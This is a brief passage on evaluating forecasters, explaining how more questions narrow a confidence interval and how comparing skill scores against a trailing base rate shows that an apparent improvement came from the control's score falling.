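Ten times as many questions would narrow the interval to between 0.001 and 0.017. An evaluator who relied on the control alone would then report an improvement that never happened. The skill scores against the trailing base rate point to the right explanation, because the forecaster's score stayed almost the same while the control's fell.
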